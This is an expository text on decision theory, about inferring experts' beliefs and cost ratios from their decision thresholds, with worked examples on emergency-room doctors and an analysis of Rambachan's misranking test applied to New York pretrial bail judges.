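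Distorted weights do not fully explain the results, because people's criteria were far from the best ones given their own weights. A better predictor was how steeply their subjective gain rose as they began to move away from the neutral criterion, which is best when probabilities and rewards are equal. People seem to have adjusted their criterion only as far as the early gains made it feel worthwhile. A doctor with accurate beliefs might do the same, and the analyst would wrongly conclude from her slope that she doubts the base rate.

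Ackermann and Landy also left out six people after the lottery task. Five had used strategies that the formula could not describe, and the sixth had calculated the average winnings. An analyst who uses a distortion measured with lotteries to correct medical decisions assumes that the formula fits everyone and that people optimise according to their own distorted weights, and both assumptions failed here.

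Changing how people respond is one way to separate their beliefs from their method of choosing. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, observers did the same task either by choosing between two answers or by setting the criterion themselves. On average, they adjusted significantly less to the changes in probability when they chose between answers. Wrong beliefs about the frequencies or the evidence should have affected both kinds of response similarly, so the difference may instead be due to probability matching, which means giving each answer about as often as it is likely to be right. A hospital could make the same comparison by asking a doctor both to decide on individual patients and to choose a cut-off on a risk score.

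The analyst can't take w from the doctor's stated confidence either. In three experiments in *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, people gave the base rate too little weight in their decisions but came closer to the right weight in their confidence reports.

### Adding a penalty for each mistake

Changing the costs can do what announced base rates cannot, which is to reveal a constant distortion. Let A be the doctor's private cost of needless treatment and B her private cost of missing an attack, both measured in money. Her cost ratio is B/A. The analyst now charges her an extra m for each needless treatment and an extra n for each missed attack. With these total costs in the threshold rule, she treats when

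b/(1 − b) ≥ (A + m)/(B + n).

Her odds are k times the true odds. At the observed threshold, therefore,

k × t/(1 − t) = (A + m)/(B + n).

This equation has three unknowns, A, B and k, so the analyst needs three thresholds. The table shows these thresholds for two doctors. The first is the doctor who uses her former hospital's base rate, with A = 1 and B = 4. The second has accurate beliefs and dreads a missed attack more than the first does. One unit could be $100.

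| Penalties | Threshold if A = 1, B = 4, k = 2.25 | Threshold if A = 1, B = 9, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| m = 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| n = 4 | 5.3% | 7.1% |

The odds at the three thresholds, o₀, o₁ and o₂, are 1/9, 2/9 and 1/18 for the doctor with k = 2.25. The analyst solves for the unknowns one at a time.

1. Dividing o₁ by o₀ cancels k and B, which leaves (A + m)/A = 2. Since m = 1, A is 1.
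2. Dividing o₀ by o₂ cancels k and A, which leaves (B + n)/B = 2. Since n = 4, B is 4.
3. Without penalties, k = (A/B)/o₀ = (1/4)/(1/9) = 2.25.

The penalty n separates the two doctors because it is the same for both, while their private costs differ. It doubles the cost of a missed attack for the doctor with B = 4 but raises it by less than half for the doctor with B = 9. The penalty m does not separate these two doctors, because both have A = 1.

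Very large penalties would reveal the distortion more directly. If the doctor had to pay 1,000 for either mistake, her private costs would hardly matter. She would then start treating at a probability of about 50% if her beliefs were accurate, but at about 31% if k = 2.25.

Small errors in the thresholds greatly change the result. If the analyst measures the no-penalty threshold as 11% instead of 10%, the inferred cost ratio falls from 4 to 2.6 and k rises from 2.25 to 3.1. Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee of accuracy to within two percentage points from 185 decisions is therefore much too imprecise here, even with 185 decisions under each of the three payment schemes.

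### When penalties do not simply add to private costs

The derivation assumes that the doctor adds each penalty in full to her private cost. If she instead counts every penalty at half its value, her thresholds imply A = 2 and B = 8. Both are twice the true costs, but the cost ratio is still 4 and k is still 2.25, because discounting every penalty equally only changes the unit in which the costs are measured.

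The problem is worse if she treats the two penalties differently. Suppose she accepts the charge for needless treatment as fair, but thinks it absurd to put a price on a missed heart attack, so she counts that penalty at half its value. The analyst then finds A = 1, B = 8 and k = 1.1, and concludes that she has a cost ratio of 8 and nearly accurate beliefs. If she ignores the penalty for missed attacks, the threshold does not move and the equations have no finite solution for B. A penalty can also reduce the private cost if paying it relieves some of her guilt.

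Laboratory results suggest that people discount rewards. Five of the eight observers who under-adjusted in Locke and colleagues' experiment gave significantly less weight to the points than to the base rate, and one did the reverse, though the difference was not significant over the whole group. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* also found that rewards moved the criterion less than information about which answer to expect did. This may be because people care more about being right than about the extra gain.

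In Locke and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the base rate and the rewards were not additive. For four observers, responses to an unequal base rate alone and to unequal rewards alone did not predict the criterion when both were unequal. An analyst who announces a base rate in one session and adds penalties in another should therefore also test the two together.

The derivation also requires k to be the same at every threshold. It varies for the doctor whose beliefs are too moderate, because her odds are the square root of the true odds. With A = 1, B = 4 and no penalties, she treats when the true probability is at least 5.9%, and an analyst who assumes her beliefs are accurate infers a cost ratio of 16. With m = 1 she treats from 20%, and with n = 4 from 1.5%. The equations then give A = 1/3, B = 4/3 and k = 4. The resulting cost ratio of 4 is correct, but only because each penalty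 happens to double her cost for the mistake it penalizes. With n = 2 instead of 4, the inferred ratio is 4.8, which is still much closer to the true ratio than 16 is.

A fourth payment scheme can reveal this mistake. With m = 3 and no other penalty, the estimated values predict a threshold of 38%, but she switches at 50%. Estimating the values uses all three thresholds and leaves none to test the equations, so an analyst should measure a fourth if possible.

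### Whether the stakes change beliefs

A heavier penalty for missing an attack may also change what a doctor believes about the patient. She might look harder for signs of an attack, or persuade herself that the patient is well. Either would make k differ between payment schemes.

Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, measured an effect of this kind in 193 students at Purdue University. A computer secretly picked urn X or urn Y, drew a ball from it and showed the student the ball's colour. The student then reported the probability that the urn was X. In most problems, the urns could have come from either of two carts with different mixtures of balls, so the same colour could be evidence for X or for Y. In half of the experiment, students received 5 tokens whichever urn the computer had picked. In the other half, they received 25 tokens if the urn was X and 5 if it was Y.

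The extra tokens had no bearing on which urn it was, but the average reported probability of X rose by 1.7 percentage points. More than 60% of the students took both carts into account, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and their reports rose by only 0.5 points. Reports rose by 8.4 points among the roughly 17% who relied on whichever cart fitted the ball better. To explain this, Qiao supposes that people give extra weight to an outcome they prefer, which can make someone who relies on one cart switch to the other.

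Under Qiao's theory, the odds within a single cart are multiplied by a factor that depends on the payments. The three-payment method rules out an odds distortion that changes with the stakes in this way. From a belief of 50%, a rise of 1.7 percentage points multiplies the odds by 1.07, and a rise of 8.4 points multiplies them by 1.4.

Suppose the penalty n = 4 makes the doctor with k = 2.25 hope more strongly that her patients are well, which lowers the odds she assigns to an attack by a factor of 1.4. Her threshold under that penalty is then 7.2% instead of 5.3%. The analyst infers a cost ratio of 9.3 and a k of about 1, which is almost exactly the mistake the penalties were meant to prevent. If the factor is 1.07 instead of 1.4, the inferred ratio is 4.6.

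Qiao's students are only loosely comparable to a doctor. Their money depended on the urn, whatever they reported, but a doctor can avoid the penalty for a missed attack by treating, so she has less reason to deceive herself. On the other hand, the extra 20 tokens were worth only 13 cents. Students who disliked risk also had a reason to report a lower probability of X, so the true effect may be larger. Qiao describes the earlier evidence as mixed. One of the studies Qiao cites found wishful thinking about losses, which would include penalties, but not about gains. It found more wishful thinking when the evidence was ambiguous, as it is for a borderline patient.

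Asking the doctor for probabilities under each payment scheme may not show whether the payments change her beliefs, because a penalty could change the probability she states without changing what she believes. Locke and colleagues' observers reported the direction of a tilt and whether their confidence in the answer was high or low. Confidence should depend on the base rate and not on the points, but some observers let both affect it and others let neither. Only one observer's reports were closest to the correct pattern, and even that observer gave the base rate too little weight.

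### Giving the doctor more information

The third kind of experiment keeps the payments fixed and gives the doctor a better test. In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) proves that an analyst can identify both beliefs and preferences from how often a person makes each choice under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst knows how the information relates to the truth, one level is enough. The result holds even when the value of each outcome depends on the state of the world.

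The underlying idea is that information affects beliefs but not tastes. UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* applies it to a manager who hires few applicants from a minority, either because he wrongly thinks they are less able or because he dislikes working with them. If he also starts to see test scores, his hiring should follow applicants' true ability more closely, by an amount that depends on which explanation is right. Similarly, better diagnostic equipment could help show whether a doctor recommends a drug because she thinks it works best or because the manufacturer pays her.

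Suppose a doctor with a cost ratio of 4 believes each patient in a group has a 20% chance of an attack. A new blood test is positive for a quarter of them, which raises her belief to 50%, and negative for the rest, which lowers it to 10%.

The analyst asks her to choose between a protocol that never misses an attack but treats a healthy patient with probability x, and one that never treats a healthy patient but misses an attack with probability y. She is indifferent when (1 − b)cx = b(1 − c)y, so she switches when x/y equals her odds of an attack times her cost ratio. That product is 1 before the test, 4 after a positive result and 4/9 after a negative one.

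Under Bayes' rule, her beliefs after the test must average out to her belief before it. If the analyst assumed that her cost ratio was 1, these products would be her odds, and her beliefs would be 50% before the test and either 80% or 31% after it. Her average belief after the test would then be 43%, not 50%, so the assumption is wrong. Dividing each product by 4 gives beliefs of 20% before the test and either 50% or 10% after it, and the average after the test is also 20%. A smaller divisor makes that average lower than the belief before the test and a larger one makes it higher, so only a cost ratio of 4 fits.

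### Why treating or not treating is too little

The calculation relied on the protocols for the distance between each belief and the threshold. If the analyst sees only whether the doctor treats, the data are just the shares of these patients she treats before and after the test. She treats all of them before it, because she is just at her threshold, and a quarter of them after it.

Another doctor might consider the two mistakes equally bad and start from a belief of 50%, which rises to 80% after a positive result and falls to 40% after a negative one. Her beliefs also average out correctly, since a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 40% is 50%. She too treats everyone before the test and a quarter afterwards. A single yes-or-no decision is therefore not enough to tell her apart from the doctor with a cost ratio of 4, however many patients they treat. The protocols would be enough, because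 after a negative result she switches at x/y = 2/3 and the other doctor switches at 4/9.

Even with richer choices, the analyst still needs the other assumption, that the doctor expects the test results to come out as they do. Suppose the analyst knows that the blood test is positive in 62.5% of patients with an attack and 15.6% of those without one. If a quarter of the results are positive, the analyst can work out that 20% of the patients are having an attack, and takes this to be the doctor's belief without needing a second level of information.

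But that 20% comes from the patients, not from the doctor. If she believes 20% when the true figure is 10%, only about 20% of the tests will be positive, and the analyst will conclude that she believes 10%. Her choices between protocols before the test still give a product of 1, so the inferred cost ratio is 9. Comparing average beliefs before and after the test also gives 9. This method can separate an expert's beliefs from her costs if she is right about how often each result occurs, but it repeats the original error for a doctor who still has her former hospital in mind.

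The averaging argument also requires her to update correctly. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did not update correctly on the AI's predictions, so the argument does not apply to people who update as they did.

### Switching between pairs with the same best policy

All these methods treat beliefs and costs as separate in the expert's mind. But a doctor could also arrive at a good threshold by trial and error, treating a little more readily after missed attacks and a little less readily after needless treatments. She might then have no definite belief about the base rate to combine with a cost.

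Sohn and Jazayeri devised a test for this in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (2021). They switched people from one combination of base rate and costs to another with the same best policy. They call such combinations metamers, after the term for different mixtures of light that look the same colour. In the emergency room, a base rate of 10% with a cost ratio of 9 is a metamer of a base rate of 20% with a cost ratio of 4, because the doctor should require evidence of strength 1 in both cases.

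Someone who has learned only the policy has no reason to change anything after such a switch, but someone who keeps separate estimates of the base rate and the costs has to revise both. If she notices the higher base rate before the lower cost ratio, she will treat too readily for a while and then return to the old policy. That temporary mistake would be evidence that she keeps separate estimates.

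Sohn and Jazayeri applied the test to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. The results supported the Bayesian account in a task where people had to time an interval, but not in a visuomotor rotation task, where people had to correct for a mismatch between the direction in which they moved and the direction they saw on a screen. The theory had seemed to explain both tasks, so its success in predicting someone's settled behaviour is not enough to show that the person has separate beliefs and costs.

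If a doctor has learned only a policy, the analyst can still work out a cost ratio that would justify her threshold at a given base rate. But that ratio may not predict her decisions after the base rate or the penalties change, because she would have to learn a new policy from experience. The analyst should therefore separate her first decisions after each change from her later ones.

### Checking a design before using it

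An analyst can check in advance whether a planned experiment could separate the explanations. The analyst describes two hypothetical doctors who fit the existing data equally well and calculates what each would do under every planned experimental condition. If both doctors would act the same way under a condition, that condition can't separate the explanations.

The doctor with k = 2.25 and a cost ratio of 4 has the same 10% threshold as the doctor with accurate beliefs and a cost ratio of 9. If the first doctor's distortion comes from a wrong base rate, a believable announcement of the true rate raises that doctor's threshold to 20% and leaves the second's at 10%. If it comes from a constant bias in reading the evidence, both thresholds stay at 10% after the announcement. A better test never separates the two doctors if the only choice is whether to treat, because both treat whenever the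 true odds reach 1 to 9. A penalty for missed attacks does separate them, but the predicted thresholds, 5.3% for the first doctor and 7.1% for the second, are less than two percentage points apart.

The analyst then has to account for having only a limited number of decisions. As Hansen and McMahon did, the analyst can simulate many experiments of the planned size, using experts whose costs and beliefs are known, and see how often the method recovers them. The simulation should include some experts who break the method's assumptions, for instance by discounting one of the penalties, because otherwise it can show only how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

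More elaborate models of this kind handle tasks with a continuous response, such as choosing where to aim. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* trains a neural network to find the best response for many combinations of beliefs, costs and uncertainty, then infers which combinations fit a person's behaviour. This gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. If a stronger belief and a higher cost have the same effect in a task, both ranges will be wide, and high values of one will be paired with low values of the other. An analyst who finds this pattern in simulated data should change the experiment before recruiting any doctors.

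## Using records of past decisions

Sometimes the analyst can't question the expert or change anything about her work, and has only records of each case's features, the expert's decision, and, in some cases, the outcome. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) works out what an analyst can infer about an expert's beliefs from such records. The article applies the method to New York City judges' decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. The theorems and detailed results are in the 2022 draft.

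Here the condition is that a defendant would fail to appear in court if released, and "yes" means detaining the defendant. A false positive is detaining someone who would have appeared, and a false negative is releasing someone who then fails to appear. The parameter c is therefore the cost of a needless detention, and a judge detains a defendant when she thinks the probability of failing to appear is at least c.

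### Missing outcomes and private information

Laidlaw and Russell's analyst knew the true probability for every case. A court's records don't provide it, because defendants who are jailed have no chance to miss court. The records show how often released defendants failed to appear, but those defendants are safer than the jailed ones if the judge has any skill. In Rambachan's other examples, outcomes are missing when the expert doesn't act. A hospital learns the result of a stress test only for patients whose doctor ordered one, and a firm learns how productive applicants are only if it hires them.

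The judge also has private information. She sees how a defendant behaves in the courtroom and whether any family came, which the files don't record. She may therefore have a good reason to release one defendant and detain another whose record is identical.

### Why the records alone rule nothing out

Suppose a judge detains 40% of defendants who have never missed a court date and 40% of those who have. Of those she releases, 4% of the first group and 30% of the second fail to appear. She seems to be ignoring past missed court dates, an obvious warning sign, but there are two ways to defend her decisions.

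She may have different costs for the two groups. If her c is 10% for people who have never missed court and 35% for people who have, accurate beliefs could lead her to make all these decisions. Or her private information may be so good that she detained only people who would have failed to appear, in which case any c between 30% and 100% would justify her decisions in both groups.

Rambachan proves that, without further assumptions, one of these defences is always available. If every recorded feature may affect the costs, the analyst can explain the decisions by giving each group its own threshold whenever the detained members of each group could have been at least as risky as the released ones. If the missing outcomes may take any value, the analyst can explain any set of decisions as those of a judge with perfect private information, even if her costs are the same for everyone.

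*Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) considers an analyst who has even less data and knows only how often the judge grants bail. An analyst who can assume any beliefs and costs for the judge can explain any rate by supposing that every defendant is exactly at her threshold, where she is indifferent between granting bail and detaining. Knowing the costs helps only a little. Suppose c is 0.2 and she detains 28% of defendants. Her average belief must be between 20% and 100% for those she detains and between 0% and 20% for the rest, so her average belief for all defendants could be anything from 5.6% to 42.4%.

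### Comparing groups with the same costs

Rambachan's remedy combines two assumptions. The first, an exclusion restriction, is that some recorded features affect what the judge believes but not how bad she finds each mistake. For example, an analyst might allow for the judge being more lenient towards younger defendants, but assume that a previous missed court date matters to her only as a sign of risk. The analyst can base such an assumption on earlier research or on the law, which may specify what ought not to matter. The analyst can also try several versions of the assumption and report how the conclusions change.

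The second assumption limits what the missing outcomes could be. New York's bail judges work in a rotation, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Judges who cover the same kind of shift in the same courtroom therefore see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases many people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, and the outcomes of those releases limit how risky the stricter judge's detainees can be.

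The table gives invented figures for a strict judge and a lenient judge who each see 1,000 defendants of every kind.

| Defendants | Strict judge releases | Of whom miss court | Lenient judge releases | Of whom miss court | Highest possible failure rate among the strict judge's detainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, never missed court before | 600 | 24 (4%) | 950 | 54 | 20% |
| Younger, missed court before | 600 | 180 (30%) | 900 | 300 | 55% |
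| Older, never missed court before | 900 | 45 (5%) | 950 | 55 | 60% |
| Older, missed court before | 700 | 175 (25%) | 900 | 255 | 60% |

In the first row, 54 of the people the lenient judge released missed court. At worst, all 50 of her detainees would have missed it too, for a total of 104 in 1,000. The strict judge saw the same mix of people, so at most 104 of hers would miss court if she released everyone. Of the people she did release, 24 missed court, which leaves at most 80 among her 400 detainees, or 20%. This limit holds even if the two judges have different costs and different private information, and even if the lenient judge detains some people the strict judge would release.

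If the strict judge's beliefs are accurate, everyone she releases has a probability of at most c given all she knows. The released members of any group must then miss court at a rate of at most c. By the same reasoning, the detained members of any group would miss court at a rate of at least c. For groups with the same costs, therefore,

highest failure rate among the released ≤ c ≤ lowest failure rate among the detained.

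The analyst does not know the rates for the detained, so she uses their highest possible values. For older defendants, the inequality puts c between 25% and 60%, so the cost ratio is between 0.67 and 3. For younger defendants, c would have to be at least 30% and at most 20%, which is impossible.

This is misranking, and the judge's private information cannot justify it. Suppose she released 100 randomly chosen younger detainees with no previous missed dates, and detained 100 of the released younger defendants who had missed court before. She would detain the same number of people. On average, at most 20 of the newly released would miss court, and detaining the others would prevent 30 missed dates. She would be better off whatever her cost ratio for younger defendants.

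Comparisons between age groups are harder to interpret. The older defendants she released after a previous missed date failed to appear 25% of the time, which is also more than 20%. But if her costs may depend on age, she may have released them because she considers it worse to jail an older person needlessly.

Rambachan also proves the converse, that if the inequality holds, some cost and some private information would make the judge's decisions optimal with accurate beliefs. Suppose c is any cost the inequality allows, and her private information sorts each group into exactly the people she released and the people she detained. The released are then no riskier than c and the detained are no safer, so her decisions are optimal. The misranking test therefore uses all the evidence against accurate beliefs that the records contain under these assumptions.

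The test cannot detect a judge who overestimates everyone's odds by the same factor k. She still ranks people correctly, so she passes, but the interval then bounds her observed threshold t rather than c. If k is 2.25 for all older defendants, their interval of 25% to 60% corresponds to a c between 43% and 77%. The true cost ratio would then be between 0.3 and 1.3, rather than the 0.67 to 3 obtained by treating t as c.

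### The New York bail study

The data cover 758,027 cases from November 2008 to November 2013 in which a New York judge made a pretrial release decision. Rambachan excludes some cases, including those heard by judges with fewer than 100 cases and those from shifts with only one judge. This leaves 569,256 cases and 265 judges, who released 72% of the defendants. About 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The test covers the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases.

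Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) had earlier analyzed the same system by comparing the judges' pooled decisions with an algorithm's. Rambachan tests each judge separately, which allows judges to differ in their costs and in how good their private information is.

Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every combination of features. With each recorded feature reduced to two values, there are 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each across all the judges. Rambachan therefore trained a statistical model on other judges' cases to predict failure to appear, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. The model is only moderately good. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the one who missed court about 69% of the time. The test is still fair with a weak model, because combining detailed groups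 can hide a misranking but can't create one. If every detailed group satisfies the inequality, so does any combination of those groups.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report the same rates of failure as the 2022 draft:

| Features that may affect the judge's costs | Judges who fail at the 5% level | Judges who fail after correction for multiple tests |
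|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is necessary because, even if all 25 judges had accurate beliefs, testing each one at the 5% level would wrongly fail about one of them on average. The last column uses a stricter standard, which limits the chance of wrongly failing one or more judges to 5%. The lowest figure in that column, 20%, represents five of the 25 judges.

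This is the source of the headline claim that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes. In the published article's summary, Rambachan gives the same figure but describes the mistakes as being about "misconduct risk" instead of failure to appear. The figure is a share of the 25 busiest judges, not of all 265. It is also a minimum, because a judge with inaccurate beliefs can pass the test if the bounds are wide or if her errors don't change the ranking.

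The failure rate is highest when judges' costs are allowed to depend on both race and felony charge, even though this extra flexibility should make their decisions easier to defend. This can happen because Rambachan rebuilt the prediction model and the risk groups for each set of cost-relevant features, so the rows do not test the same groups.

Among the judges who fail at the 5% level, the largest misranking always involves defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig test only the middle six tenths, every judge passes. They also calculate what share of a judge's decisions one would have to set aside before the rest became defensible. If race and age can affect costs, this share ranges from 6% to 42% across the failing judges, with a median of 31%.

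The weakest point in the data is the assumption that judges were assigned nearly at random. The defendants seen by lenient and strict judges did not differ significantly overall, but the younger Black defendants did. The differences were small, but they matter because for most of the failing judges the largest misranking involved Black defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore tried a second method that doesn't use the assignment. It assumes that the risk of detained defendants is at most some multiple of the risk of released defendants with similar records. They varied that multiple widely, and a large share of judges still failed.

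In 2019, New York changed the conditions under which judges can set bail, so the results may not describe its current judges.

### What the thresholds show about beliefs

A failed test shows that something is wrong, but not what. To find out, Rambachan allows the judge to be mistaken about the risk in each group while still reading her private information correctly. Her odds distortion, k, can then differ between groups. Within one group she is like the doctor with the wrong base rate, so her observed threshold t fixes only the product of belief error and cost:

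k × cost ratio = (1 − t)/t.

Rambachan calls t the reweighted utility threshold. As before, given the records, t must be at least the failure rate among the released members of the group and at most the highest possible failure rate among the detained members.

If two groups have the same cost ratio, dividing one group's equation by the other's removes it:

k for group A / k for group B = [(1 − t)/t for group A] / [(1 − t)/t for group B].

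For the strict judge's younger defendants, t is between 30% and 55% in the group that had missed court before and between 4% and 20% in the group that had not. The products are therefore between 0.82 and 2.3 for the riskier group and between 4 and 24 for the safer one. Dividing the first range by the second, the riskier group's k is between 0.03 and 0.58 times the safer group's. This relative error is below 1, so the judge underreacts to the difference in risk, meaning that the odds she assigns to the two groups are closer together than the true odds.

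Rambachan compares the highest and lowest tenths of predicted risk for the New York judges who failed. Some of the estimated ranges are too wide to be useful, but all the informative ones are below 1, so these judges also act as if dangerous and safe defendants were more alike than they are.

### Two judges with the same relative error

The method does not determine whether a judge underestimates the riskier group, overestimates the safer group, or does both. Rambachan gives an example in which the true probabilities for two groups are 80% and 20%. One judge believes they are 67% and 33%, and another believes they are 75% and 43%. Assigning each judge a cost ratio shows how the remaining ambiguity arises.

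| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the riskier group (true probability 80%) | 67% | 75% |
| Belief about the safer group (true probability 20%) | 33% | 43% |
| k for the riskier group | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| k for the safer group | 2 | 3 |
| Relative error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cost ratio | 3 | 2 |
| Observed threshold for the riskier group | 40% | 40% |
| Observed threshold for the safer group | 14% | 14% |

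The second judge's odds are 1.5 times the first judge's in both groups. That factor cancels when the analyst compares the groups, leaving a relative error of 0.25 for both judges. The first judge's cost ratio is 1.5 times the second's, which offsets the difference in beliefs, so the two judges have the same thresholds and make the same decisions if they have the same private information. An analyst with unlimited records would know that the judge who made the decisions underreacts by a factor of four, but not whether she considers a missed court date three times or twice as bad as a needless detention.

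To find the cost ratio, the analyst needs another source for the value of k in at least one group. The judge's cost ratio would be 6, the product for the safer group, if she were right about that group, and 1.5 if she were right about the riskier one. Asking her for a probability in a single group could therefore be enough to find the ratio, as long as she reported the belief she acts on.

The relative error also depends on the assumption that she reads her private information correctly. Suppose instead that she knows the true risk in each group but gives what she sees in court twice its proper weight, so evidence that should double the odds quadruples them. Her cost ratio is 2.25, and the true risk among younger defendants is 10% for those who have never missed court and 36% for those who have.

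In the safer group, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must reach her threshold of 4 to 9, an increase by a factor of 4. She squares the strength of the evidence, so evidence with a strength of 2 is enough, and her observed threshold is odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. The same calculation gives an observed threshold of 33% for the riskier group. Both figures are within the strict judge's ranges in the table of four groups.

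This judge would fail the misranking test and appear to underreact to the defendants' records, when her actual mistake is to trust her own impressions too much. An experiment that varies the base rate has the same problem, since it measures only the weight on the base rate relative to the weight on the evidence. Rambachan suggests that judges may not pay enough attention to the recorded features, but leaves formal tests of the reasons for later work.

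The misranking test detects unevenness in how a judge uses different kinds of evidence. A judge who underweighted the record and her private information equally would pass it, even though she would be too moderate about everything. Her belief would still rise steadily with the true probability given everything she knows, and her threshold would be the same in every group.

### If the exclusion restriction is false

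A failed test rejects the joint claim that the judge's beliefs are accurate and that the excluded features do not affect her costs. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and give family circumstances as an example of a possible problem. Marital status isn't in the records, but the judge may learn in court whether a defendant is married. That could affect both the risk and how bad she thinks detention would be.

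For instance, single parents may miss court more often because they have nobody to look after their children, and the judge may also think it especially bad to jail them. Suppose c is 0.45 for single parents and 0.15 for everyone else. She would then be right to release a single parent with a 30% risk and detain someone else with a 20% risk. If many of the younger defendants who had missed court before were single parents, she would fail the test even though her beliefs were accurate.

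The direction of the New York result makes some violations less worrying. A judge might have less sympathy for people with bad records, which would lower her c for high-risk defendants. Her threshold would then be lower for them than for low-risk defendants, but underreaction implies a higher one. Costs alone could explain the underreaction only if the judges considered it worse to jail a high-risk defendant needlessly than a low-risk one, as in the case of the single parents. In the table, c would have to rise from 20% or less to 30% or more.

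Rambachan also calculates what would happen if an algorithm replaced the failing judges. For cost ratios between about 1.25 and 3.3, replacing them entirely either brought no improvement or made the outcome worse. The judges' private information may be useful enough in the middle of the risk range to outweigh their mistakes elsewhere. An algorithm that decided only the cases in the two highest and two lowest tenths of predicted risk never did worse than the judges, whatever cost ratio Rambachan used to evaluate the outcomes. (Because of the missing outcomes, these comparisons use the worst result compatible with the data.)

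This is evidence against the idea that the failing judges merely have an unusual cost ratio, but it does not address the objection about single parents. The evaluation counts every needless detention as equally bad, so it would count a judge's special concern for single parents as a mistake.

### If the expert cares about another outcome

The test also assumes that the analyst has chosen the outcome the judge is trying to prevent. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "omitted payoffs" for the problem that an algorithm may predict one outcome while the decision-maker cares about another. A judge who worries mainly about violent crime may release people who often forget court dates and detain dangerous people who rarely miss them. Her decisions would look like misranking to an analyst who measured only missed court dates.

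Bail is a better setting than most for answering this objection. New York asked its judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2017) likewise describes the legal objective of bail judges as narrow and measurable, unlike that of sentencing, which requires judges to balance aims such as retribution and mercy. But an analyst inferring a judge's costs needs to know what she actually cares about, and that may include more than the law tells her to consider. For example, she may give weight to the risk of a newspaper story about a murder by someone she released.

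Rambachan and Ludwig therefore repeated the test with other outcomes. When the outcome was either a missed court date or a new arrest, at least 64% of the judges failed the test. If judges are trying to prevent both, most of the 25 make systematic mistakes. But if they follow the law and consider only court dates, the 64% may just reflect a badly chosen outcome. In a further version, judges could consider missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, and at least 20% still failed.

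That last version still gives a percentage point of violent crime risk the same weight as a percentage point of risk of a missed court date. In Rambachan's definition, the cost of needless detention and the cost of wrongful release sum to 1 for each of the three outcomes. Under the threshold rule, the judge therefore compares the sum of the three probabilities with a single threshold.

Many judges would probably disagree with that. Suppose a judge considers a violent crime ten times as serious as a missed court date. She releases a group with a 40% risk of missing court and a 1% risk of violent crime, and detains another with risks of 10% and 8%. If we ignore non-violent crime, the risks add up to 41% for the group she released and 18% for the group she detained, so she fails the test. With her weights, the totals are 50 and 90, so she ranked the groups correctly. An analyst could repeat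 the test with violent crime weighted more heavily and see how many judges still fail, but could not tell from the records which weights are right.

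## Comparing thresholds between experts and between groups

Rambachan compared groups with the same costs and learned how a judge's belief errors differed between them. An analyst can instead assume that two experts have the same belief error and learn how their costs differ.

For one expert, the odds at the observed threshold equal c/(1 − c) divided by k. Dividing one expert's equation by another's gives

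(threshold odds of expert 1) / (threshold odds of expert 2) = {[c₁/(1 − c₁)] / [c₂/(1 − c₂)]} × (k₂/k₁).

If the two experts have the same k, the last factor is 1. The analyst then learns how their costs compare without knowing what k is. In terms of cost ratios,

inferred ratio 1 / inferred ratio 2 = (k₁/k₂) × (true ratio 1 / true ratio 2).

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Three doctors work in the emergency room where 10% of arrivals are having a heart attack. Doctors A and B came from the hospital where the share was 20%, and both still assume 20%. Doctor C knows that the share here is 10%.

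| Doctor | True cost ratio | Odds distortion (k) | Observed threshold | Inferred cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.25 | 10% | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2.25 | 18% | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 14% | 6 |

The analyst gets the cost ratios of A and B wrong, but correctly finds that A's is twice B's. However, the analyst also finds that A's ratio is 1.5 times C's, when C's is actually 1.5 times A's.

The comparison has to use odds because the doctors' shared error does not cancel from the difference in percentages. The thresholds of A and B are 8 percentage points apart but would be 13 points apart if both doctors had accurate beliefs.

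The distortion also has to multiply all odds by the same factor. If two doctors' beliefs are too moderate, with odds that are the square root of the true odds, a twofold difference in their cost ratios looks fourfold. The analyst would still be right about which doctor has the higher ratio. That holds for any distortion g that the doctors share, because g is increasing, so the doctor with the lower c has the lower threshold.

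Two experts are most plausibly assumed to share an error when they are the same person at different times. Suppose a hospital promises to defend its doctors against lawsuits over missed heart attacks, and doctor A's threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Whatever her k, her cost ratio has halved, provided her beliefs didn't change over the same period. A training day on chest pain in the same month would invalidate the comparison.

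Doctors may disagree about the probability of a disease more than one would expect. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of the probability of a urinary infection before testing spanned a ninefold range in odds. If practitioners act on such estimates, two with identical costs could appear to have cost ratios that differ by a factor of nine.

An analyst who can question the doctors can check this without knowing any true probabilities. If A and C both state a probability for the same patients, dividing A's stated odds by C's cancels the true odds and leaves k₁/k₂. Here that ratio would be 2.25 for every patient. Dividing the apparent 1.5 by 2.25 gives 0.67, the correct comparison of their cost ratios. This works only if the doctors state the beliefs they act on, or misstate the odds by the same factor.

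### Unequal thresholds as a sign of unfairness

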